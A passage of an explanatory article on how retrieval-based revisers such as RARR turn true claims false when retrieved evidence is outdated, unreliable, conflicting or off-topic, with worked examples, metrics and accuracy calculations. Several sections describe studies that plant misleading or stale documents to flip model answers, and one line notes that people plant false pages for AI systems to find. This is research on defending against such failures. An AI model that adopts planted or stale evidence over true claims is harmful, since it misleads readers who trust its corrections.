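# Over-correction of true claims by revisers misled by retrieved evidence

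## How a system checks and rewrites text against retrieved evidence

Over-correction means making a true statement false while correcting a text. It can happen when software takes a passage from a language model, looks up documents on the web or in a private collection, and rewrites whatever the documents contradict. Such software can remove errors, but it can also introduce them if the documents are outdated, unreliable or about something else.

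A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and in the process picks up a great deal of information about the world. The knowledge it can use without consulting any documents is called parametric knowledge, after the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is incomplete and becomes outdated. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, chose heart medicine as a test bed partly for this reason. The European Society of Cardiology updates its guidelines every few years, so what a model learned in training is often out of date, and one wrong threshold or drug class can change a clinical decision. Models also produce fluent statements that have no source. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations.

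Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to reduce errors by giving a model documents before it writes. It helps, but *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that such models still add material of their own, ignore the documents, or contradict them. Masimov and colleagues point out that when an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which sentence is at fault and whether the search or the writing caused the error.

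Verify-and-revise systems check a text after it has been written. The system picks out the claims in the text, which are single statements that can be checked as true or false. For each claim, it fetches retrieved evidence, meaning passages from a search engine or a document store, and it rewrites the claims that the evidence refutes. Every rewrite therefore has a verdict and a supporting passage that a person can inspect. The part that does the rewriting, or the system as a whole, is called a reviser. It needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, so it can work on the output of any model.

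### RARR, step by step

RARR stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. Attribution is how well cited evidence supports a text, whether or not that evidence is true. Gao and colleagues built RARR on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The implementation is now outdated, but later revisers still follow RARR's plan or are defined by how they differ from it.

Almost every step in RARR uses a prompt that gives the model a handful of worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. One of the worked examples is a short passage stating that air flow switches back and forth between the nostrils, and that during sleep it switches about every 45 minutes.

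The system first turns the passage into search queries. For the passage about the nose, these include "How often does your nostrils switch?" and "What is nasal cycle?" RARR runs the prompt that generates these questions three times and pools the results to cover every point that needs checking. Gao and colleagues also tried using the sentences themselves as queries, but found that this can favor articles that repeat a claim over articles that contradict it. Searching for a sentence that named California as the biggest producer of peaches returned an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article saying South Carolina had overtaken California.

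RARR then sends each query to Google Search and takes the first five web pages. It slides a four-sentence window down each page to extract candidate snippets, and a separate, smaller model scores each snippet for relevance to the query. RARR keeps only the top-scoring snippet, even though the five pages may contain several different answers to the question. The relevance score doesn't account for who published a snippet or when.

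The next step, called the "agreement gate" in the public code from CMU, Google Research, and UC Irvine, determines whether the passage is revised. The model receives the passage, the query and the snippet, writes out the answer to the query that each text implies, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the passage stays as it is. The nose passage implies 45 minutes and the snippet implies about two hours, so the passage goes on to be revised.

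Gao and colleagues showed that the gate is useful by removing it. One passage stated that ocean currents brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved snippet was a general remark that ballast water is a major pathway for non-native marine species. It did not contradict the passage, but without the gate the editor replaced the ocean currents with ballast water.

When the gate opens, the model identifies the part of the passage that is wrong, then writes out the whole passage again with that part corrected. In the nostril example, the edited passage gives the switching interval as about two hours. To stop the editor from rewriting everything, RARR discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.

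Gate and editor run on one snippet at a time. Write *x* for the original passage, and *q*₁, *e*₁ for the first query and its snippet, *q*₂, *e*₂ for the second, and so on. Then the procedure is:

- *y*₀ = *x*
- *y*ᵢ = Edit(*y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ) if the gate finds that *y*ᵢ₋₁ and *e*ᵢ disagree about *q*ᵢ
- *y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The system therefore applies the second snippet to text that the first may already have changed, and it never compares the result with the original passage. It also never compares the snippets with each other. If two snippets bear on the same claim and the wrong one comes first, the edit based on the right one may correct the error, but if the wrong one comes last, the error remains. The outcome can therefore depend on the order of the questions, which is unrelated to the quality of the sources.

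Finally, RARR assembles an attribution report, a list of at most five snippets that accompanies the revised text. It tries every possible set of snippets and keeps the one with the highest coverage. To calculate coverage, it takes the highest relevance score in the set for each query and adds these scores together. Because this selection is also based on relevance, a snippet that caused a bad edit can reappear as the citation for that edit.

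This often works, and Gao and colleagues report that RARR raised attribution while leaving most of the wording intact. For example, one passage credited the song "If She Knew What She Wants" to Henry Roth. The search found a page that named Jules Shear as the writer, and RARR replaced Roth's name with Shear's.

### How NBC became MeTV

The same steps can also introduce an error into a true claim, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. PaLM had written that "In the Heat of the Night" was a police drama from MGM Television, which "aired on NBC from September 8, 1988 to May 3, 1992". Gao and colleagues note that the network was correct, since the show did air on NBC in the 1980s.

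The paper gives the snippet and the result but not the query, which was presumably something like "What channel did In the Heat of the Night air on?" The top snippet was a single line inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, taken from metv.com, the site of a channel that shows the series in reruns. It matches the query very well because it contains the show's title and a channel's name.

The gate compared the two implied answers, NBC from the passage and MeTV from the snippet, and let the edit through because they differed. The editor replaced "NBC" with "MeTV" and left the rest of the sentence alone. This took four character changes, which is within the limit of 50 for edits. In the revised passage, the series airs on MeTV from 1988 to 1992, but those are the dates of its original run, and MeTV picked it up much later.

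The procedure made this edit the same way it replaced Henry Roth with Jules Shear. In both cases, the editor adopted a different name from a single snippet.

### An assumption built into the prompts

The gate's prompt contains eight worked examples, four that end in agreement and four in disagreement. In every disagreement, the snippet is correct. The worked answer for the nose passage reads "Your nose's switching time is about every 2 hours, not 45 minutes", which treats the snippet's figure as fact. The edit prompt is more one-sided. Its template for a new case stops at the words "This suggests", and in all seven worked examples the sentence continues by declaring some part of the statement wrong, followed by a fix that matches the snippet. Neither prompt shows the model how to answer that the snippet is wrong.

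The gate checks whether the text and the evidence disagree, and the editor is instructed to make the text agree with the evidence, but no step checks whether the evidence is correct.

Some of the examples are also less precise than they look. The nose passage gives a figure for sleep, while the snippet gives an average and does not mention sleep. In another example, the text places the roots of social work in the 1800s and the snippet places them in the 1880s. The worked answer treats this as a disagreement, although the 1880s fall within the 1800s as most people use the phrase. A third example describes a company established in 1854 with "a history of over 160 years". The snippet says it was incorporated in 1905, which may not be the year it was founded. The model answer changes 1854 to 1905 but keeps the 160 years. These examples do little to teach the model to check whether two statements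 are about the same thing, though that is not enough to blame them for the MeTV edit.

That question matters for the MeTV case because the MeTV page was accurate. It invited people to watch reruns of the show, which has no bearing on which network first broadcast it. A more careful gate would have caught this, and a stronger model might well make the mistake less often. But suppose the search had returned a page that wrongly stated that ABC was the network in those years. The text and the snippet would then disagree, so a perfect gate would report the disagreement and a perfect editor would replace the true claim with ABC. Better reading would not prevent this error, because the evidence itself would be false.

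Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their system because a claim can be attributed to a source and still be wrong. They also state that their work does not address whether a source is trustworthy or what to do when sources conflict. They suggest that users concerned about this can restrict the search to a collection they trust.

### Revisers in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have changed much of the process around the gate and the editor, for example by searching for one fact at a time. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, argue that machine-generated questions miss some facts in an answer and stray from others. Their system, FIDES, cuts the answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with names, splits each sentence into separate facts, and uses each fact as its own query. The remaining steps are close to RARR's. FIDES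 retrieves five web pages, takes one top snippet, uses a verifier to label the result as conflict or no conflict, and makes an edit if there is a conflict.

Another change is to correct everything in one pass. Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, report cutting the delay by up to 40 times compared with earlier correction systems. They object to RARR partly because of the resources it uses and partly because they think its chain of edits can introduce new errors. RAC retrieves documents once for the whole task and splits the text into facts. When the original answer already drew on retrieved documents, RAC labels each fact True, False or Not Mentioned, corrects the False ones and keeps the others. Li and Flanigan define "True" as meaning that the documents contain a statement with the same meaning, and "False" as meaning that they contain a similar statement with a different meaning. They acknowledge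 that incorrect documents can directly cause the method to fail.

Other systems are agents, in which a model plans its own steps and can search more than once. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a checker computes the share of claims in a section that the evidence supports. If the share falls below a threshold, the failed claims become new search queries, and a revision agent uses the results to rewrite the unsupported sentences. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a proofreading agent for Chinese professional writing. It draws up a to-do list and works through it, editing directly or, for factual claims, searching first. Its verification tool confirms that an edit points to exactly one place in the text, but does not check whether the edit is true. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an agent that only checks claims. It plans a range of searches and then judges whether it has enough evidence to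 stop.

Repeated search can protect a true claim from a mistaken correction if the first search missed the passage that supports it. It helps less when the available sources are wrong about the claim. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) states that correction systems often rely on a single retrieval channel, so any bias or gap in that channel carries over into the revision.

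The instruction to the editor has changed the least. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) includes the prompt for an agent that revises draft fact-checking articles. The agent must ensure that "every cited sentence is genuinely supported by the cited URL's evidence", and it may rewrite a sentence that fails, find a better citation for it or delete it. The option to find a better citation is an improvement on RARR because it can save a true claim that was checked against an irrelevant page. The prompt still does not include the option of keeping a claim because the page is mistaken.

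Two recent designs account for the quality of the evidence. Masimov and colleagues check it before the system runs. They built their collection from four cardiology guidelines and compared every table and figure with the original by hand, so that a claim that contradicts a record also contradicts the guideline. This is sensible where an authoritative text exists and someone is willing to check the records against it, but it doesn't help on the open web.

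*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers passages for and against each claim and links them in a network of probabilities. A passage from a reliable source starts with a high probability of being true, for example 0.99, and one from a weaker source starts lower. The system then computes how likely each claim is, given all the passages together, and marks it false if the result is below 0.5. Several good pages can therefore outweigh one bad page, which could not happen in RARR. Someone still has to decide which sources count as reliable. Every claim starts at exactly 0.5, however likely the model that wrote the text was to get it right.

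## What counts as over-correction, and how it is measured

A claim is either true or false before a revision and either true or false after it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The claim survives, perhaps in different words |
| True | False | Over-correction |
| False | True | Successful correction |
| False | False | The reviser missed the error or failed to repair it |

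A revision is over-correction only if it changes a true claim to a false one. A reviser that replaces a true claim with an error from a retrieved page has over-corrected, even if it copied the page faithfully. Over-correction is hard to count because evaluators must check whether each claim was true without relying on the evidence the reviser used, which may be wrong.

Research on proofreading uses "over-correction" more broadly. Kai and colleagues apply it to any needless change to clean text. Many of the changes they saw were stylistic, and the models' output gave vague reasons for them, such as "more formal" or "more standard". Such edits are a nuisance, but they don't make true claims false.

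A failed repair is different again because it starts from a false claim. Kai and colleagues found one among the official answers of an older Chinese dataset. The input called the U.S. Constitution a typical flexible "line law", a typing error for "constitution". The official answer fixed the typing error but still called the Constitution flexible, although it is usually regarded as rigid. RARR did something similar with a passage arguing that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. It corrected five fingers to four but kept the conclusion, which was already false.

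Deleting a true claim is not over-correction, because it doesn't make anything false. Gao and colleagues ran an older reviser, EFEC, on a passage about a government pay commission in India. The passage named the judge who headed the commission, and the retrieved evidence confirmed his name. EFEC cut the passage to one sentence giving the year the commission was created, which removed true information without adding anything false. Deletions still need a separate count, because a reviser that deleted everything would never over-correct.

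A reviser can also make a true claim false without being misled by evidence. Suppose a text names a new minister and the model, whose training ended before the appointment, changes the name back to the old one. This is over-correction caused by outdated parametric knowledge, and an accurate document might have prevented it. Rerunning the model with an accurate passage helps distinguish such errors from those caused by misleading evidence, as does checking whether the new error matches what the misleading passage stated. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both checks in *RAG-Stress*, which tests question answering. They give each model an original passage and an altered version, and count an error only when the model adopts the specific wrong answer they planted.

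### Hard cases

Some claims are true when written and false later. "Reading's owner is Dai Yongge", a sentence about an English football club that appears in the instructions to RARR's human raters, is true only until he sells the club. The sensible convention is to judge a claim at the time it is about. After a sale, replacing the owner's name is a correction on a page that is supposed to be current, but over-correction in a match report from before the sale. The sentence about NBC is in the past tense and gives its dates, so no later rerun can make it false.

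Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) follow a similar convention in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. For events after a model's training, they test only whether the model accepts accurate evidence. They don't reward it for keeping its earlier view, because that view is out of date or missing.

A reviser may also make a true claim vaguer, for example by changing "aired on NBC" to "aired on American television". The new claim is still true, so this loses information but is not over-correction. It may be a reasonable response to conflicting sources. But a vaguer claim can be literally true and still mislead. Gao and colleagues mention the sentence "John ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean that he left a few. If John ate them all and a reviser changes "all" to "some", the new sentence is literally true, but most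 readers will believe something false. It seems right to count that as over-correction, though a strictly literal checker would not.

The error rate also depends on what counts as one claim. The NBC sentence gives a network, a start date and an end date, so changing the network may count as one error or three. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring whole sentences, noting that linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. Error rates from studies that divide text differently are therefore not directly comparable.

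### Why a false edit can score well

RARR's evaluation doesn't ask whether a claim is true. It measures attribution and preservation. For a revised text *y* and a set *A* of evidence snippets, attribution is:

Attr(*y*, *A*) = average of AIS(*s*, *A*) over all sentences *s* in *y*

AIS stands for "Attributable to Identified Sources". A human rater gives a sentence 1 if the evidence fully supports it and 0 otherwise. For use during development, Gao and colleagues replace the rater with a model that estimates NLI(*e*, *s*), the probability that snippet *e* implies sentence *s*, and they take the most supportive snippet for each sentence:

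Attr-auto(*y*, *A*) = average over *s* in *y* of the largest NLI(*e*, *s*) for any *e* in *A*

Neither formula has a term for whether the evidence is true. Raters are also instructed to give a sentence full credit if one snippet supports it, even when another contradicts it.

Preservation compares the revised text with the original text *x*:

Pres-Lev(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

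Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. An unchanged text scores 1, and a completely rewritten one scores 0.

The sentence "It aired on NBC from September 8, 1988 to May 3, 1992." has 54 characters. Changing "NBC" to "MeTV" took four character edits, so the preservation score is 1 − 4/54, or 0.926. In a passage of 1,000 characters, the same false edit would score 0.996. The penalty depends on the length of the passage, not on how serious the mistake is.

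Gao and colleagues multiply this score by a rater's judgment of intent, which is 1 if the revision fully keeps the original's intent and 0 if it does not. The instructions tell raters to ignore differences in factual detail, so this judgment can miss a false edit. One example in the instructions compares two passages that put the budget of Britain's National Health Service for the same year at £176.5 billion and £118 billion, and gives "very similar" as the correct rating. Under that rule, swapping one network for another keeps the intent, and the combined preservation score stays at 0.926.

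For comparison, Gao and colleagues edited 30 other passages by hand, changing as little as possible, until the evidence supported every sentence. Their edits scored 88% on preservation. Good corrections normally lower the score slightly, so the NBC edit would not stand out.

Attribution is harder to score here because the MeTV snippet does not mention the dates. A strict rater should give the edited sentence 0, but the automatic score might be higher, since Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes high for sentences that raters had rejected. Suppose the search had instead returned a page that stated the whole false claim, with MeTV as the network and the dates of the original run. The false sentence would then score 1 for attribution and 0.926 for preservation. RARR's summary score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres), which is 0.96. If that page were the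 only evidence, leaving the true sentence alone would score 1 for preservation but 0 for attribution, and therefore 0 overall.

The metric works as intended here because it measures agreement with a source. It is misleading only if someone takes a high score to mean that the revised text is more accurate.

### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Scoring the truth of claims before and after revision solves that problem but creates another. Most claims in a good text are true, so a reviser has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

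In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The retrieved evidence wrongly contradicts 10% of the true claims (90) and rightly contradicts 80% of the false ones (80). The reviser rewrites every contradicted claim, which makes the 90 true ones false. It corrects 90% of the 80 false claims (72) and leaves the other 8 wrong.

The text now has 900 − 90 + 72 = 882 true claims. Accuracy has fallen from 90.0% to 88.2%, even though the evidence was right about most of the true claims and most of the false ones. More than half of the 170 claims the reviser rewrote were true to begin with.

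A short formula shows when revision stops being worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true at the start, *h* the share of true claims that the reviser breaks, and *f* the share of false claims that it fixes. The reviser loses *hp* of all claims and gains *f*(1 − *p*), so accuracy changes by:

*f*(1 − *p*) − *hp*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even rule:

*h* = *f*(1 − *p*) / *p*

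In the example, *f* is 80% of 90%, or 0.72, and *p* is 0.9, so the break-even value of *h* is 0.72 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.08. The reviser breaks 10% of the true claims, which is more than the break-even rate of 8%.

The same reviser would be very useful on a worse text. In the table, *f* stays at 72% and *h* at 10%, and only the quality of the original changes.

| True before revision | True after revision | Break-even value of *h* |
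|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.0% | 72% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 18% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 8% |
| 95% | 89.1% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 89.8% | 0.7% |

Solving the rule for *p* gives the turning point, *p* = *f* / (*f* + *h*), which is 87.8% for this reviser. The reviser improves texts with accuracy below that level and damages texts above it.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested a method that tells a model where its reasoning went wrong and has it try again from that point, with no retrieval involved. By the paper's calculations, on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, the method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. Those figures imply that it broke about 6.7% of the right answers and fixed about 44% of the wrong ones, so it would lower accuracy for a model that starts above about 87%.

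The table assumes that *f* stays the same as the original text improves, which may be optimistic. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that a stronger model makes fewer shallow mistakes, so those that remain are harder to fix. This work involved no retrieval, and a document can supply an answer that a model could never have worked out. But if the pattern carries over to revisers, they will fix a smaller share of the errors in a better model's text, which also contains more true claims that they could wrongly change.

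Running the reviser again does not necessarily help. With the rates in the example, a second pass would take accuracy from 88.2% to 87.9%, and further passes would bring it closer and closer to the turning point of 87.8%. This is because the number of claims broken in each pass approaches the number fixed. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes revision with the same two rates and cites independent work by Liu and Meng, who use them to model repeated self-revision. If a reviser never broke a true claim, repetition would be very effective. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula for that case, which in the notation used here is:

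accuracy after *t* passes = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵗ(1 − *p*)

With *f* at 0.72 and *p* at 0.9, two passes would reach 99.2%. Both calculations assume that every pass has the same chance of fixing each remaining error. A real reviser that retrieves the same wrong page again will probably treat it as support for its earlier false edit.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many true claims a reviser broke. In the worked example, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A reviser that broke 18 true claims and fixed nothing would show the same fall with far fewer false edits. A rise in accuracy can also include many broken claims. Gao and colleagues extracted short answers from their revised texts and found that RARR had raised accuracy by roughly 5% on one set of factual questions. If that means five more correct answers per hundred, RARR may have fixed five and broken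 none, or fixed 15 and broken ten.

Accuracy can also make very different models look alike. Sun and colleagues tested models as fact-checkers, first without evidence and then with misleading evidence on the claims they had judged correctly. DeepSeek-v3 ended with correct verdicts on 45.1% of all claims and Qwen3-32B on 44.7%, but the misleading evidence had lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy by 19 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 43.

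To detect over-correction, a test has to record the answer a model gives before it sees any evidence. Most of the measures below start from this closed-book answer.

| Measure | Items it covers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading rate | Questions with a correct closed-book answer | Share on which the model gives the planted wrong answer after reading an altered passage |
| Persistence rate | Claims judged correctly without evidence | Share still judged correctly after the model reads misleading evidence |
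| Correction rate | Claims judged wrongly without evidence | Share judged correctly after the model reads accurate evidence |
| Margin | Both groups of claims | Correction rate + persistence rate − 1 |
| Edit rate on clean text | Text with no known errors | Edits per 100 characters, ideally 0 |

The misleading rate, from Zhou and colleagues, is based on cases where a model answers correctly without documents, then switches to a wrong answer that an altered passage supports. For example, if the correct answer is "Tomb Raider" and the passage supports "Uncharted", the case counts only if the model switches to "Uncharted". It does not count if the model names a third game or gives both answers. This makes it fairly clear that the passage caused the counted errors, but it leaves out cases where the passage merely confused the model. A correct answer without documents may also be a lucky guess,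 and Zhou and colleagues note that they measure a change in behavior, not stable knowledge.

The misleading rate covers only the questions a model answered correctly without documents, so the set differs between models. Out of 1,000 English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly without documents, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, answered 541. A misleading rate of 20% would mean about 182 lost answers for GPT-5.6 and 108 for Mistral-7B. The rate alone does not show how many correct answers a model started with, and a fair comparison of two models requires questions that both can answer.

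For verdicts with only two options, the persistence rate is nearly the inverse of the misleading rate. A model that abandons "true" can only move to "false", so 1 minus the persistence rate is the share of correct verdicts that it gives up. On open questions, a model can abandon the right answer without adopting the planted one. Sun and colleagues also exclude cases where the model declines to answer. That keeps the measure clean but omits cases where a reviser might usefully leave the claim alone and ask a person to check it.

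A persistence rate also covers only cases where the reviser has received misleading evidence. Calculating *h* from it requires knowing how often that happens. In the worked example, the reviser received misleading evidence for 10% of the true claims and followed it every time. If it had rejected that evidence half the time while still accepting all the accurate evidence, *h* would have been 5% and accuracy would have risen to 92.7%.

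The persistence rate has to be read alongside the correction rate, because a model that ignored all evidence would have a perfect persistence rate. Sun and colleagues combine the two in the margin, which is positive when accurate evidence corrects a model more often than misleading evidence corrupts it. The margin gives both rates equal weight however many of the claims are true, so it agrees with the break-even rule only when half of them are. In the worked example, subtracting *h* from *f* gives 0.72 − 0.10 = +0.62, a large positive value even though the reviser made the text worse.

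The margins that Sun and colleagues publish can also depend heavily on a small minority of claims. They ask each model for its verdict several times without evidence and call the verdict confident if it never changes. They then calculate one margin for confident verdicts and one for uncertain verdicts, and add them. Only about 7% of DeepSeek-v3's verdicts were uncertain, but they contributed about 0.110 of its total of +0.235, while confident verdicts contributed about 0.125. Zhou and colleagues instead report harmful changes and beneficial corrections as separate rates, so readers can weight them for a particular text.

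All of these measures test answers or verdicts. A reviser also has to rewrite the text, and it can make mistakes there even if its verdict was right. The edit rate used by Kai and colleagues measures the rewriting directly. On text without errors, every edit is unnecessary, so this measure requires no closed-book answers or planted evidence. But it counts a changed comma and a changed drug dose equally, and it does not show whether an edit made anything false.

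On text that does contain errors, the edit rate is even less informative. The reference corrections for one part of the dataset, which mixes language errors with factual errors, amount to 0.72 edits per 100 characters. Kai and colleagues tested two systems that matched this rate exactly, but 72% of the edits matched the reference corrections in the system built on GLM-4.7, compared with only 40% in the one built on the small model Qwen3-4B. Some of the remaining edits may have been valid alternatives, because the scoring accepts a single reference correction.

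## Outdated, unreliable, conflicting and off-topic evidence

The page that led RARR to replace NBC with MeTV was accurate but was not about the show's first run. Other passages mislead because they are outdated, were wrong from the start, or contradict one another. Each problem needs a check at a different point in the process.

| Evidence | What is wrong with it | Where a reviser could catch it |
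|---|---|---|
| Outdated | It was correct once, but not at the time the claim is about | The search, by looking for later documents |
| Unreliable | It was wrong when someone published it, or its source gives little reason to believe it | The choice of sources, before the gate runs |
| Conflicting | Two or more passages give different answers to the same question | A comparison of the passages with each other, before any edit |
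| Off-topic | It may be true, but it does not settle whether the claim is true | The agreement gate |

A passage can belong to more than one row. For example, two pages often conflict because one is outdated. But a check that works for one row can be useless for another. A perfect gate would reject the MeTV page but accept a clear, relevant page from ten years ago.

### Outdated evidence

In the peach example from Gao and colleagues, the wording of the query determined which article RARR found. The neutral question led to the newer article, which named South Carolina instead of California. Gao and colleagues give no production figures, so the example doesn't show which article is correct. If the newer one is, the neutral question helps RARR correct a text that names California. But the same question can also expose a true claim to contradiction. If it returns the older article for a text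 that already names South Carolina, RARR would replace the correct answer with an outdated one.

Many search systems have no good way to prefer the newer page. They convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions differ only in that number, so they score almost the same, and the search may return either. The paper also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, which answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

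If the search returns an outdated page, the model often treats it as correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One concerns beta-blockers, which were once routine after a heart attack even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Another concerns the Chevron doctrine, under which U.S. courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

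For each reversal, Ahmed and colleagues wrote two documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer, based on dated official sources. They counted a failure only if a model answered correctly without documents and then incorrectly when given the old one. Under a neutral prompt, this happened on 30% of 53 questions for a Llama model and 37% of 51 for a Qwen model, both small samples. Telling the models to follow the document roughly doubled both rates. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly without documents, but 74 of its 83 correct medical answers became incorrect when it was given a single outdated document.

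The same study found that models adopted the answer in an up-to-date document 97–100% of the time. They could therefore use documents very well, but were much worse at working out which ones still applied.

A disagreement between a model's claim and a retrieved page doesn't show which one is out of date. Llama 3.1 has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, so it could not have learned that the Supreme Court would overrule Chevron the next year. If it writes that courts must defer to agencies and a 2025 page contradicts this, the page is right. But a newer model could correctly write that Chevron has been overruled and be contradicted by a page from 2020.

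A model's own memory may also be out of date. Ahmed and colleagues also asked the medical questions without documents. All 12 models did almost perfectly on reversals that predated their training by years, but on recent reversals GPT-4o's accuracy was 76% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons. Still, a model is most likely to need a document when a change is recent, because its memory is then likely to be least reliable.

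Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help models recognize outdated advice. They used 50 cases in which advice was reversed on a known date, and showed four models the same old document twice. The prompt gave a current date before the reversal the first time and after it the second. Changing only this date made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt also included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

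The passage itself will rarely contain that information. A page written about the Chevron doctrine in 2020 could not have included the date the doctrine ended. That date has to come from a later document, so the search is the best place to catch the problem.

Some dates attached to evidence can make a model's answers worse. A stored web page may carry the date it was downloaded, which is unrelated to when its contents were last updated. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each labeled with its version date. In one pair, the 2024 version listed the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the 2025 version listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question asked about his team on July 16, 2025, when the Bruins were the right answer. They then assigned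 download dates of July 16 and July 17 to the two versions, and swapped only those dates in a second prompt.

Across 595 pages, giving the older version of each page the download date that matched the question lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Outdated answers replaced most of the lost correct answers. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when models were explicitly told not to choose by download date.

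This mistake is strange because the label with the version date showed which page was newer. It seems to depend heavily on the model. Letting Qwen3.5 reason before it answered cut the loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, and the effect on the Wikipedia pages was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Removing download dates from the prompt might help a reviser built on a small open model, while one built on a leading model can probably handle them.

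### Unreliable evidence

Unlike an outdated page, an unreliable one may never have been right. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched Google for the release date of season 5 of the television series *Prison Break*. One result correctly said that the season premiered on April 4, 2017, and ended on May 30. Another gave May 30 as the release date, perhaps because its writer had confused the premiere with the finale. If a reviser saw only the second page, it would change a correct April 4 to May 30. The gate could not prevent this, because the page is relevant and does disagree with the text, so the system has to catch the error earlier, when it chooses its sources.

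Pages containing misinformation may be uncommon in ordinary search results. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each, and experts attributed disagreement between results to misinformation for only five questions. The researchers suggest that search engines rank poor pages lower. However, they chose questions from existing datasets, so the figure is not an estimate for all searches. The annotators also took the correct answer from the search results, so they could easily have recorded no conflict if every result repeated the same error. Some people plant false pages for AI systems to find, and a reviser that copies one makes the same kind of error as if it had copied an honest mistake.

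A passage can convince a model without being true. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested which passages convince models, using controversial yes-or-no questions. A model read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and the paragraph that matched its answer counted as the winner. The paper also asked models directly whether they found a paragraph persuasive. These judgments had little correlation with which paragraphs won, so asking a model to rate its evidence may reveal little about what will sway it.

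Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of the source. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects, such as people, buildings and products. The two tables in each pair differed in a single detail, such as someone's nationality. The sources were also fictional, so the 13 open-weight models tested could not use prior knowledge of the topic or of a particular newspaper.

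Each model chose between answer A and answer B, first without sources and then with a source attached to each table. The measure of preference was:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A. For example, suppose a model is undecided at 50% without sources, and moves to 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency is +0.20. Subtracting the first probability removes any liking the model already had for one of the answers.

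Overall, the models favored government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when nothing else is known, though an agency can be wrong and an account can attract followers for bad reasons. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

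Many websites copy from one another. If ten pages repeat the same mistake, a reader who traces them back will find a single source, but a model may count them as ten separate sources. A system like FactCorrector, which combines passages according to their reliability, could also overcount them if it treats copies as independent evidence.

A preference for some sources over others also cannot help if the model never sees where the evidence came from. RARR's worked examples introduce the snippet with the words "I found this article" and omit the publisher.

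A model's confidence may not drop when its evidence is poor. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models used unreliable evidence to reach correct answers, but their confidence did not reflect its unreliability. A reviser that questions a page only when the model's confidence drops could therefore miss many bad pages.

### Conflicting evidence

Search results conflict when they give different answers to the same question. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They retrieved up to ten Google results for each of a set of questions that an earlier dataset had labeled unambiguous, then asked trained annotators whether different results supported different answers. For example, when asked when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out, the results suggested 2 July 2011, 17 June 2003 and the end of the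 2010s.

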